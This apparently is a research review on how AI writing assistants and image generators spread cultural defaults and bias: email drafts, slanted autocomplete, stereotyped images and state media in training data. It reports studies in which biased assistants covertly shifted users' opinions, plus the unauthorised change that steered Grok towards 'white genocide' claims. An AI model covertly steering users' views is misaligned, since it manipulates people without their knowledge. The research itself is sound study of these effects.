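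The Indian participants were also probably more familiar with American culture than most Indians, since Prolific operates in English and 85 per cent of them had a university degree. This could have made the effect smaller, because their writing had less room to become more American. The effect could also have been larger if people used to working online accept suggestions more readily. The study provides little evidence about someone writing in Tamil on a phone.

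### Drafts that pull in either direction

GPT-4o was the only assistant in that experiment, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a Western default from the effect of having any assistant. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* reports a better test, in which Sakai and colleagues offered each person two complete email drafts, one direct and one indirect. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants, all full-time employees, each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided, and for each of the other two they could click a button to get a draft, which they were free to edit or ignore.

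The emails dealt with three awkward situations: asking for leave at short notice, objecting to the boss's plan and refusing an assignment. In the indirect draft of the leave request, the writer apologises five times while asking for three days off for a friend's wedding. In the direct draft, the writer doesn't apologise and says that missing the wedding "is truly not an option".

The researchers scored each email by counting hedges, apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. The unaided Japanese emails contained significantly more of these than the American ones. The table shows how much the emails written with each draft differed from the same people's unaided emails.

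| Participants | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing moved towards the draft's style in both conditions, and moved much further when that style was foreign to them. The influence therefore doesn't require a Western model and a non-Western user, since Americans given a very apologetic draft also wrote apologetically.

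The researchers suggest that a culturally foreign draft is more disruptive, but simple arithmetic could produce most of the difference. Participants kept nearly all of the draft, which made up between 87 and 95 per cent of the final email on average. Suppose someone normally uses 8 markers per 100 words and writes 10 per cent of the email, leaving the rest as drafted. A familiar draft with 9 markers per 100 words gives an email with 8.9, a shift of 0.9, while a foreign draft with 4 gives an email with 4.4, a shift of 3.6. The foreign draft has the larger effect here only because it starts further from the person's usual rate. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the foreign draft than of the familiar one (87 against 90 per cent), and the Americans kept about the same amount of each.

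Differences between individuals also nearly disappeared. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra marker in a person's unaided email was associated with a change 0.93 markers lower, so someone who started one marker more indirect than a colleague was only 0.07 markers more indirect after using a draft. Some of this would happen without AI, because nobody writes three different emails in the same style. The experiment can't show how much, because each person wrote only one unaided email. That email always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the later ones, although neither would push the same people in opposite directions depending on the draft.

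The drafts in the experiment differ more in directness than those people usually get. The researchers generated 54 drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each type of email, they used the scenario with the largest gap between its most direct and most indirect draft. The three direct drafts came from English prompts and the three indirect ones from Japanese prompts, and the researchers translated them as needed. Across all 54 drafts, those from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.75 for those from English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese is therefore likely to get something more indirect than the direct drafts in the experiment.

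The results also cover only people who opened both drafts. That was 96.6 per cent of the Japanese participants but only 64 per cent of the Americans. One American who opened neither said that writing from how they really felt was "more genuine". Among Americans in general, offering a draft would have a smaller average effect than the table suggests.

### Judging an idea instead of having one

A complete draft can change an email simply because people keep its text. Short suggestions require more decisions, and in *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people make those decisions. They interviewed 19 British and American participants who had just written about whether social media is good for society, with help from a version of GPT-3 instructed to favour one side. In each interview, they replayed the writing session and asked what the participant had been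 thinking at particular moments.

Standard theories of writing hold that people begin by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, this search often stopped almost as soon as it began, because a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds and the writer started reading it. The writer then decided whether the suggestion was acceptable, usually based on whether they agreed with it or at least didn't disagree. Finally, they changed a few words or added an example from their own life, but often kept the underlying idea. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default".

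The interviewees felt in control throughout because they could reject or delete anything, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. Even rejected suggestions influenced some participants, who wrote counterarguments on topics the assistant had raised. One participant thought the assistant's vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic, and began to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. Perceived authority, as well as convenience, can therefore affect how people write.

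To see whether this happened more widely, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the writer would mention it by 3.97. If 20 per cent of people would otherwise mention addiction, for instance, that increase would bring the figure to about 50 per cent. When the researchers counted only words people typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65, which would bring 20 per cent to about 29 per cent.

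These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions followed from what people had already typed, so someone who had begun to write about addiction would see suggestions about addiction. Comparing the two versions of the assistant is more convincing, since the experiment assigned people to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch and finding information. In some experiments with slanted assistants, people's beliefs also changed afterwards, which is a separate effect.

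The same process could explain why the Indian participants kept their own festivals but may have described them more generically. A writer who loves biryani will reject the suggestion "sushi" because it is false, but may accept "because of its rich flavors" because it is true, and then has less reason to recall the date chutney. If so, users are most likely to correct a model's most obvious cultural mistakes, while accepting bland phrases that fit any festival. Nobody has tested this directly, and Bhat and colleagues studied an openly opinionated assistant and writers from two Western countries.

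### Scientific papers outside the laboratory

Experiments last less than an hour, and participants have little at stake in the text. Scientists care how their papers are written, and researchers can examine millions of those papers. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.65 million papers published from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. The researchers classified a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained words that had become much more common since ChatGPT's release, such as "delve". They measured how similar each abstract was to those of American papers from the same field and year.

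Compared with other papers in the same journal, the AI-assisted ones moved closer to American writing after 2022. The increase in similarity was 0.15 per cent in 2023 and 0.4 per cent in 2024. Even the 2024 increase was only about a tenth of the usual variation between papers, although the scores were already high and had little room to rise. When the researchers required two telltale words instead of one, they found a smaller increase in 2024 and none in 2023. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) similarly found that the styles of native and non-native English speakers converged only among researchers who used GPT for revision.

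This trend began before people wrote with language models. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to predict authors' native language from abstracts in computational linguistics. The better classifier was right 72.8 per cent of the time for papers published up to 2015, 65 per cent for 2016 to 2022 and 63.3 per cent for 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant. It coincided with the arrival of good machine translation, but other things also changed, including the papers' topics. The study used 50 abstracts per language in each period, so it could have missed a modest further decline.

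Language models can remove more of these traces than they have so far. When the researchers had models rewrite the oldest abstracts, a combined accuracy score fell from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the models. Authors are unlikely to have a model rewrite every abstract, so this drop is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of current practice.

The study gives mixed evidence on whether the shared style is American. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the classifier labelled more of them American, and the share of the oldest British ones it recognised fell from 56 to 11 per cent. But European authors' use of "the" and "a" in recent papers has fallen towards the level once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano take this as a sign of a style that language models tend to produce rather than of native English. Filimonovic and colleagues compared papers only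 with American ones, so their results can't show whether the shared style is specifically American.

### Erasure or wanted help?

Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as "concrete evidence of AI colonialism". They argue that Western companies collect data and cheap labour from poorer countries, build models that treat Western norms as standard, and sell the models back to those countries. Users there adopt these norms by accepting the models' suggestions, and their text then trains later models. They also warn of "cognitive imperialism". Because writing shapes thinking, people who constantly see another culture's phrasing might come to regard their own culture as inferior.

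The experiment tested one step of this argument, whether people adopt suggested text, and it measured their essays, not how they see their culture. In the email study, an indirect draft changed Americans at least as much as a direct one changed the Japanese, so the influence can run in either direction. An unequal supply of defaults could make it colonial, with Indians regularly seeing suggestions that suit Americans and Americans seldom seeing suggestions that suit Indians. GPT-4o's suggestions of pizza and Christmas are evidence of this inequality, but models write more indirect drafts in Japanese, which shows that the inequality varies with the language and the task.

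Filimonovic and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation. Scientists who are not native speakers of English spend longer writing, face prejudice from reviewers and often pay professional editors for changes much like those an AI can now make. The movement towards American writing was strongest where help was scarcest, among teams based in a single country whose language is distant from English and in lower-impact journals. If the tools let these researchers publish more, science could gain a wider range of ideas even as its prose became more uniform. They leave open whether this is inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard.

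Indian users in Agarwal and colleagues' study also benefited from AI. With it, Indians finished 35 per cent faster and Americans 31 per cent faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues base their claim that Americans gained more on the speed gained per accepted suggestion. That measure might show that the suggestions suited Indians less well, but it doesn't show that Indians would have preferred to write without them.

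Each interpretation can be right about a different kind of text. Readers of a chemistry abstract rarely want to know where the author grew up, but the details of a family's Diwali are most of the reason to write about it. Even in science, a writer may choose the international style without liking it. A researcher in Hanoi may be glad of software that helps her get past reviewers and still resent that they mark down Vietnamese-sounding English.

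### What the writers themselves want

The text people keep from a draft is poor evidence of the style they prefer. After the email experiment, Sakai and colleagues asked participants which of the two drafts had felt more natural or appropriate. Among the Japanese participants, 49 per cent chose the indirect draft, 19 per cent chose the direct one and 23 per cent said both were equally natural. Among the Americans, 30 per cent chose the direct draft, 22 per cent chose the indirect one and 40 per cent said both. So only 42 per cent of the Japanese participants found the direct draft, whose style was foreign to them, at least as natural as the indirect one. Yet when they were given the direct draft, on average 87 per cent of the text they sent came from it.

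This is closer to evidence for erasure than against it, but a draft that feels unnatural can still be useful, and the participants weren't actually sending these emails. Interviews show both dissatisfaction and appreciation. Black users in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) described feeling excluded and pressured to conform, and one corrected a chatbot several times but still couldn't get it to write dialogue with the right "ethnic feel". In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a Hausa speaker praised the translations but found that chatbots struggled with tone and cultural fit, while an Arabic speaker found a chatbot's replies as consoling as a real person's. These accounts show that some writers want something different from what chatbots give them, but not how many writers do or for which kinds of writing.

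In a better study, researchers would ask people before they write who their readers are, how they want to sound and which details matter to them. They would then offer a local and an international style side by side, equally easy to choose and with neither as the default. If Indian writers chose the international style for a journal abstract and kept it when they reread it a week later, that would be evidence that they want the help. If they chose the local style for an essay on Diwali but accepted the international one whenever it appeared first, the default would be overriding their wishes.

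To learn whether writers prefer to sound international or feel pressured to, the researchers could tell some of them that reviewers would ignore style. A writer who wants to sound international for her own reasons should make the same choice either way. If she goes back to her usual English when reviewers ignore style, she wanted to get past the reviewer, and changing the reviewing rules might help her more than a writing assistant would.

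## Does exposure to skewed outputs change what people think is normal?

Most experiments on how AI output changes people's minds concern political opinions, gender or race, so any conclusions about culture have to be inferred from them. No published experiment appears to have given people a chatbot that defaults to one culture's norms and asked them what most people do or approve of. Existing experiments show that skewed suggestions and images can change opinions and expectations within a single session, although a well-designed study of gender stereotypes found no such effect.

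Two studies from September 2026 come closest to a direct test. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards "personal focus". People's own priorities could shift in this way without any change in what they think others value. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked about norms before and after a period of chatbot use, but these were norms about using chatbots. By the end, participants agreed more that it is acceptable for people to seek advice from a chatbot (a rise of 0.17 points), to seek friendship from one (0.47) and to share intimate information with one (0.74).

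These are injunctive norms, so the study shows that researchers can track such beliefs over time. But the rises are simple before-and-after differences, and answering the same questions twice could explain part of them. Participants with personalised chatbots ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice than the control group.

### Opinions picked up while writing

Text suggestions from a biased language model can shift people's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that it was either good or bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social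 media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Convenience can't fully explain this, since the survey offered no suggestions to accept. Good arguments may not explain it either. If the assistant had gradually persuaded people, their posts should have moved closer to its view as they wrote, but the posts favoured that view from the first sentence. The researchers suggest that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that she believes it.

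Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The GPT-3 result has held up with later models. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to favour the tests, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

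The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had stated their opinions weeks earlier. The 2023 experiment had asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had written, when the assistant could already have affected their memory. Compared with their earlier answers, people in the second experiment who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

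In the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group could mislead. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true in the first experiment, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position than the control group did, and the comparison understates how far they moved.

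In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

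A more pointed warning can work in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic policy on which they disagreed with most economists, and the model tried to change their minds. Some had first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The model was less persuasive with them. That warning named a rival group, and the model was openly arguing, so people knew what to resist. A notice that a chatbot's training text is mostly American might put off someone who sees America as a rival and have little effect on anyone else.

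The assistants in the writing experiments were much more slanted than a cultural default. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas without being told to favour a side, and most ordinary suggestions carry no cultural assumption. The shift of half a point therefore shows what a strong slant can do in a few minutes. No experiment has compared this with the effect of a weak slant encountered every day, which could be smaller or larger.

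### Who looks like a financial manager?

Opinions about fracking are quite different from beliefs about what is normal. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in all, one of which came closer to testing such beliefs. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44 per cent of financial managers.

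Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw a series of screens, each showing three of the Stable Diffusion pictures for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They picked white men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The difference between the two changes is seven percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 13.

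These percentages measure how readily a white man comes to mind as the typical manager, not how many managers participants thought were white men. A person who believed that white men were the largest of the six groups, even at 30 per cent, should have picked a white man every time. How readily someone comes to mind as typical is part of what people mean by "normal", and the pictures changed it. The researchers told participants that an AI had made the pictures, but nobody claimed that they were representative.

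In another of the experiments, people learned a bias from an AI algorithm without copying its answers. They estimated what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right, then saw the algorithm's estimate, which was 25 points too high on average. Because they answered before seeing the algorithm's figure, any bias had to come from earlier rounds. Over five blocks of trials, their estimates averaged about five points too high, and the bias grew as they went on.

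In relative terms, an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates about as much as the biased one distorted them, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. They underestimated how much they had learned from the biased algorithm, which fits the writing experiments, where most users of a slanted assistant thought it was balanced.

### A bare answer from a machine

Glickman and Sharot also found an exception to the general result that calling a source an AI gives it no extra influence. In this experiment, people looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw someone else's answer and could change their own. The answers came either from an AI or from earlier participants, and the researchers labelled some correctly and some falsely. The table shows how often people changed their answer when it differed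 from the one they were shown.

| Who gave the answer | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "another participant" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

The label mattered far more than the real source. People switched about two to three times as often when they thought they were disagreeing with a machine.

Participants in the persuasion experiments read arguments they could judge for themselves, while participants in this experiment got a one-word answer and could judge it only by its source. The human source was also an ordinary participant rather than an expert. A cultural default, like the one-word answer, usually comes without reasons. But it is reasonable to think that software can average 12 faces better than a person who glimpsed them, and people may not assume that it also knows more than a person about table manners.

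The label had less effect on the bias that people carried into later judgements. The AI in this experiment called 65 per cent of the sets sad, although only half were. People who knew they were seeing an AI's answers judged each set before seeing the AI's answer, and the share they called sad rose from 51 per cent in the first block to 61 per cent in the sixth. The share reached about 55 per cent when the AI's answers were labelled as human, and also when human answers were labelled as AI. It hardly changed when human answers were labelled as human. Both the label and the consistency of the AI's errors therefore contributed.

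### When people already have a picture in mind

A skewed sample should influence people most on subjects they know least about. Experiments with Google's image search, which predate the current image generators, support this. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) compared searches for "person" made from 52 countries in the local language, and found more pictures of men in countries with greater gender inequality. Men made up about nine in ten of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, and about half in Iceland and Finland.

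The researchers then showed 130 Americans pictures of four occupations that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter), in the same ratios. Participants chose a woman as more likely to work in the occupation 58 per cent of the time after seeing an equal mix of men and women, and 31 per cent of the time after seeing nine men for each woman. They were also more likely to choose a female applicant for a job in the occupation after seeing the equal mix.

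Of these experiments, this one comes closest to transferring one society's pattern to another. Americans saw the gender ratio of a Turkish or Finnish search page and took it as information about wig-makers. The transfer was artificial, because the ratios came from searches for "person" and the researchers applied them to other subjects. Still, the result suggests how a reader who knows nothing about Spanish restaurants might learn the wrong tipping custom from a few confidently stated examples.

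Pictures may have an especially strong effect on what people think is normal. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans use Google to find descriptions of occupations, and those who searched for pictures ended up with stronger gender associations than those who searched for text. A photograph of a doctor shows the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave open. Pictures also show many cultural details that text can omit. A story can mention breakfast without naming the food, but DALL-E 3 had to include specific foods when asked to draw one, and it produced pancakes, bacon and eggs.

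*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) provides the most important evidence against a general effect of skewed pictures. It reports three studies with 1,881 Americans. Participants chose prompts from a list, supposedly to try out a new image generator, and saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, six stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse. Afterwards, they took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. People who sort faster when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do get a positive score, which means they associate brilliance more with men than with women.

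In the first study, stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the stereotype. People who saw only pictures of objects such as birds and DVDs scored 0.20 on average. Those who saw only men as physicists and only women as nurses scored 0.18, and those who saw a milder version, with one exception in every four pictures, scored 0.15. For the version without exceptions, the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.16 standard deviations.

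Pictures that reversed the stereotype, with female physicists and male nurses, lowered the score to 0.10 in the first study. In the second study, the score was significantly lower than in the group that saw no pictures, but not significantly lower than in the group that saw pictures of objects. In the third, it was slightly higher than in the object group. Averaging the three comparisons with the object group gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations ((0.29 + 0.13 − 0.08) ÷ 3), which could easily be chance. Sim and colleagues mention that they ran the third study in February 2025, when American news was full of disputes over diversity programmes, but they do not claim to know why the effect disappeared.

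Stereotyped pictures changed people's choice of a financial manager but not their association of men with genius. Sim and colleagues suggest this is because people already hold the association so firmly that a few more examples add nothing. The average score was far below the test's maximum of 2, so any ceiling was on the pictures' effect rather than on the test's scale. Vlasceanu and Amodio's results only partly fit this explanation. Male-heavy pictures did not make participants more likely to expect men in the experiment with 130 people, but they did in a follow-up with 137 people.

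The exposure may also have been too short. Participants saw only 48 pictures of people at work, whereas the bias in the face experiment took hundreds of trials to build up. Yet a single page of pictures changed what people thought about wig-makers, so brief exposure can have an effect when the subject is unfamiliar.

The choice of test probably matters more than either. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers and asked who was likely to be a financial manager. Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of physicists and nurses, then tested whether they associated men with brilliance, which the pictures did not directly address. The stereotyped pictures showed equal numbers of women and men. To change the score, a participant would have had to learn something about physicists and then extend it to intelligence in general.

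The two results suggest that people may also learn specific expectations about culture from a model more easily than broad attitudes. Someone who keeps seeing bacon and eggs in a model's outputs might come to expect them at an unfamiliar hotel without thinking any less of her own breakfast. Agarwal and colleagues fear that constant exposure to Western phrasing will lead people to see their own culture as inferior. Sim and colleagues looked for that kind of broad change in attitude and did not find it, but their study was a single session about gender.

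People with strong expectations also resist suggestions that conflict with them. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people wrote short stories, some with one-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. When every suggestion went against a stereotype, for example by making a president female, people wrote more stories that broke the stereotype in some cases. But they overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. A family in Java is likely to resist an American account of Javanese families in much the same way, but it knows less that could contradict an American account of Brazil.

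### Does the change last?

Almost all these experiments measured people within minutes of exposure. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish whether the bias lasts, and Dolan notes the same gap in the writing experiments. The best-known evidence that it lasts comes from three 2023 experiments by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, which Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* describes. Each had about 200 participants, who sorted patterns of coloured dots, representing tissue samples, into healthy and diseased. Some had help from a supposed AI that made systematic errors on the hard cases.

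When the help stopped, these people kept making the same kind of error on new patterns. In one of the experiments, 80 per cent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing errors is not enough to prevent people from learning them. The results show that a bias can persist after the advice ends, but not that it lasts through a week of ordinary life, when people also see other examples from friends, colleagues and television.

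Comparing heavy and light users could reveal slower changes, but it is hard to tell whether the use or the attitudes came first. Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators endorsed more sexist statements. Years of seeing stereotyped pictures might explain this link. Men also scored higher than women on most of the sexism measures, so the link might instead arise if men use image generators more.

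Researchers can look for lasting change outside the laboratory by studying vocabulary. The spread of words such as "delve" in scientific abstracts is weak evidence of changed habits, because a model may have written those sentences. Speech is better evidence. In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours, including "delve", had become more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model helped write, and others may have picked the words up from papers or colleagues. Even if ChatGPT is the ultimate source, a person can say "delve" more often without changing any belief about what is normal. The finding makes it plausible that people absorb habits from models, but it is little evidence that they absorb values or customs.

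### Back into the corpus

If people absorb a model's habits, some of what they write afterwards will end up in later models' training data. Text that people publish with AI help can already end up there, because web archives copy public pages regardless of who wrote them. How much of this text survives filtering, and how much it changes later models' defaults, is unknown.

Glickman and Sharot measured one cycle of such a loop. People judging sets of faces called 53 per cent of them sad, when the true share was 50. An image classifier trained on those judgements called 65 per cent sad, and the next group of people, who saw its answers, also shifted towards answering "sad". The researchers traced the amplification to noise in the labels. When they trained the classifier on labels that were accurate except for a 3 per cent bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 per cent. When they trained it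 on random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad, because the best guess for a picture that contains no useful information is always the more common label.

A question that names no country also gives a language model little information about which custom applies. The most common answer in the training data is then often the safest guess, even if it was only slightly more common than the others. The comparison with a classifier is loose, because a classifier that must choose one label exaggerates a majority more than a chatbot that samples its words.

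An invented example shows how the parts of a loop fit together. Suppose that a corpus contains two views on some custom, with 60 per cent of the text favouring view A and 40 per cent view B. The model sharpens these shares by squaring them and rescaling the results to add up to one, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69 per cent

If the next corpus is 70 per cent human text, still at 60 per cent for A, and 30 per cent model text, the share of A becomes

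0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 69 ≈ 63 per cent

The later rounds depend on whether people change what they write. If their own writing stays at 60 per cent A, the human-written 70 per cent of each new corpus stays the same, and the overall share of A levels off between 65 and 66 per cent. If people adopt whatever share the latest corpus contains, the share of A passes 90 per cent after eight rounds and keeps rising, so view B nearly disappears, even though the model and its sharpening are the same in both cases.

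The numbers are illustrative and can't be used to predict what happens in real corpora, because developers filter their data, post-training can reverse a majority, and people have sources of information other than models. In the example, though, filtering out text written by models would remove the distortion only in the first case, which is why the effect on readers matters so much to the argument about homogenisation.

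### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether cultural defaults change what people think is normal, researchers would need to vary the defaults and keep everything else the same. They could randomly assign people to use one of two equally fluent and helpful versions of a chatbot for six months. One version would have its ordinary defaults, and the other would follow local customs unless the user asked for something else. Comparing these two groups would isolate the effect of the cultural skew. Comparing them with a third group, which would receive no chatbot from the researchers, would show what changes when people use a chatbot more.

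The study should run in several countries and languages, such as in India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Spain and the United States. Some Americans should get a version with Indonesian defaults. In the experiment with Japanese and American emails, drafts influenced writers from both countries, and outputs might influence beliefs in both directions too.

Questions about norms would have to keep apart several things that "normal" can mean. Researchers might ask:

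- Out of 100 families in your city, how many would expect an adult son to consult his parents before changing jobs? (descriptive norm)
- How many would disapprove if he did not? (injunctive norm)
- Do you think he should? (personal view)

A chatbot that keeps advising people to put their own preferences first when making decisions might change what they think is common without changing what they think is right. Someone could conclude that young people in Jakarta now make such decisions by themselves, and still think it wrong.

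Researchers would also need the true figures, from a representative survey in each city. People are often mistaken about their neighbours, and a chatbot could correct them. Without those figures, researchers couldn't tell whether people who shifted towards the model's answer were becoming better or worse informed. Some questions should concern foreign countries, where people know less, and the sample should include teenagers and recent immigrants, who have less experience of local adults' customs.

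The effects could be small, so the groups would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 15.7/d² people in each. That is about 390 per group for a difference of 0.2, similar to the opinion shifts in the 2023 writing experiment, and about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. If people also answer the same questions before the study begins, and their first and last answers correlate at 0.7, the study needs only 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²) as many people. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 800 per group in each country.

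Participants would inevitably also use other chatbots, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. With consent, the researchers could record how many cultural assumptions each person encountered. They should still mainly compare the groups as assigned, because people who ask more questions about family life may differ in other ways. A final survey, three months after the supplied chatbots were switched off, would show whether any change in people's sense of what is normal had lasted.

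## How does unplanned bias differ from deliberate promotion of one culture's views?

A skew can be deliberate in two ways. The people who produced the training text may have meant to persuade its readers, and the developer may have meant the model to answer as it does. Nobody seems to have been trying to spread American tipping customs when ChatGPT interpreted a small tip in Madrid as frugality. But when a model praises China's political system, somebody may well have been trying to spread that view, whether the officials who scripted newspaper articles in the training corpus, the company that trained the model, or both. The table gives a real case for each combination.

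| | The developer did not intend the skew | The developer intended it |
|---|---|---|
| The writers did not set out to persuade | ChatGPT on tipping in Madrid | Google's Gemini on pictures of people |
| The writers set out to persuade | American models on Chinese politics, when asked in Chinese | DeepSeek on Chinese politics |

The Madrid answer can be explained without deliberate promotion of American views. People who write about tipping in American restaurants are mostly describing their own lives, and OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from portraying Spanish diners as stingy.

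The other cases come from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that Nature published in May 2026. They recall that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in 2024, after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. Google said the system would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity. It had wanted more variety than its training pictures supplied, but not these results, so a developer can intend a skew without intending all its consequences.

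Intent can be unclear even within one company. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards the topic, and called the change unauthorised. Whoever made the change presumably wanted the result, even if the company did not.

### State media in American models

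China's Publicity Department scripts articles to persuade Chinese readers, and the central government directs newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues asked whether this text also affects models whose developers have no such aim.

They began with 530,694 newspaper articles based on such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the total. The share was close to this average among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but between 3 and 24 per cent among those that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

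The researchers point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, state text was still 12 times as common. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had lost its obvious link to the state before any model learned from it.

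Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the first half of each. The models' completions closely matched the original endings for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had very probably seen state media in training, but the test doesn't show that this changed their answers.

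The third study tested that directly. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained some versions on scripted articles, some on other state-controlled news on similar topics, and some on general Chinese web text, then gave all of them the same post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers that GPT-4o judged more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

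For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model described China as autocratic, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as democratic.

Only this study varied the training text, so only it can show that state media causes a slant. The result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1. But in the experiment, the state articles came at the end of pretraining, and the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are mixed in with everything else, so the effect could be much smaller.

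With commercial models, the researchers could change only the question. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons for questions about China. For other subjects, the share was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would give, so the model was not more positive in Chinese about everything. When AI judges replaced the assistants, the share for China was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

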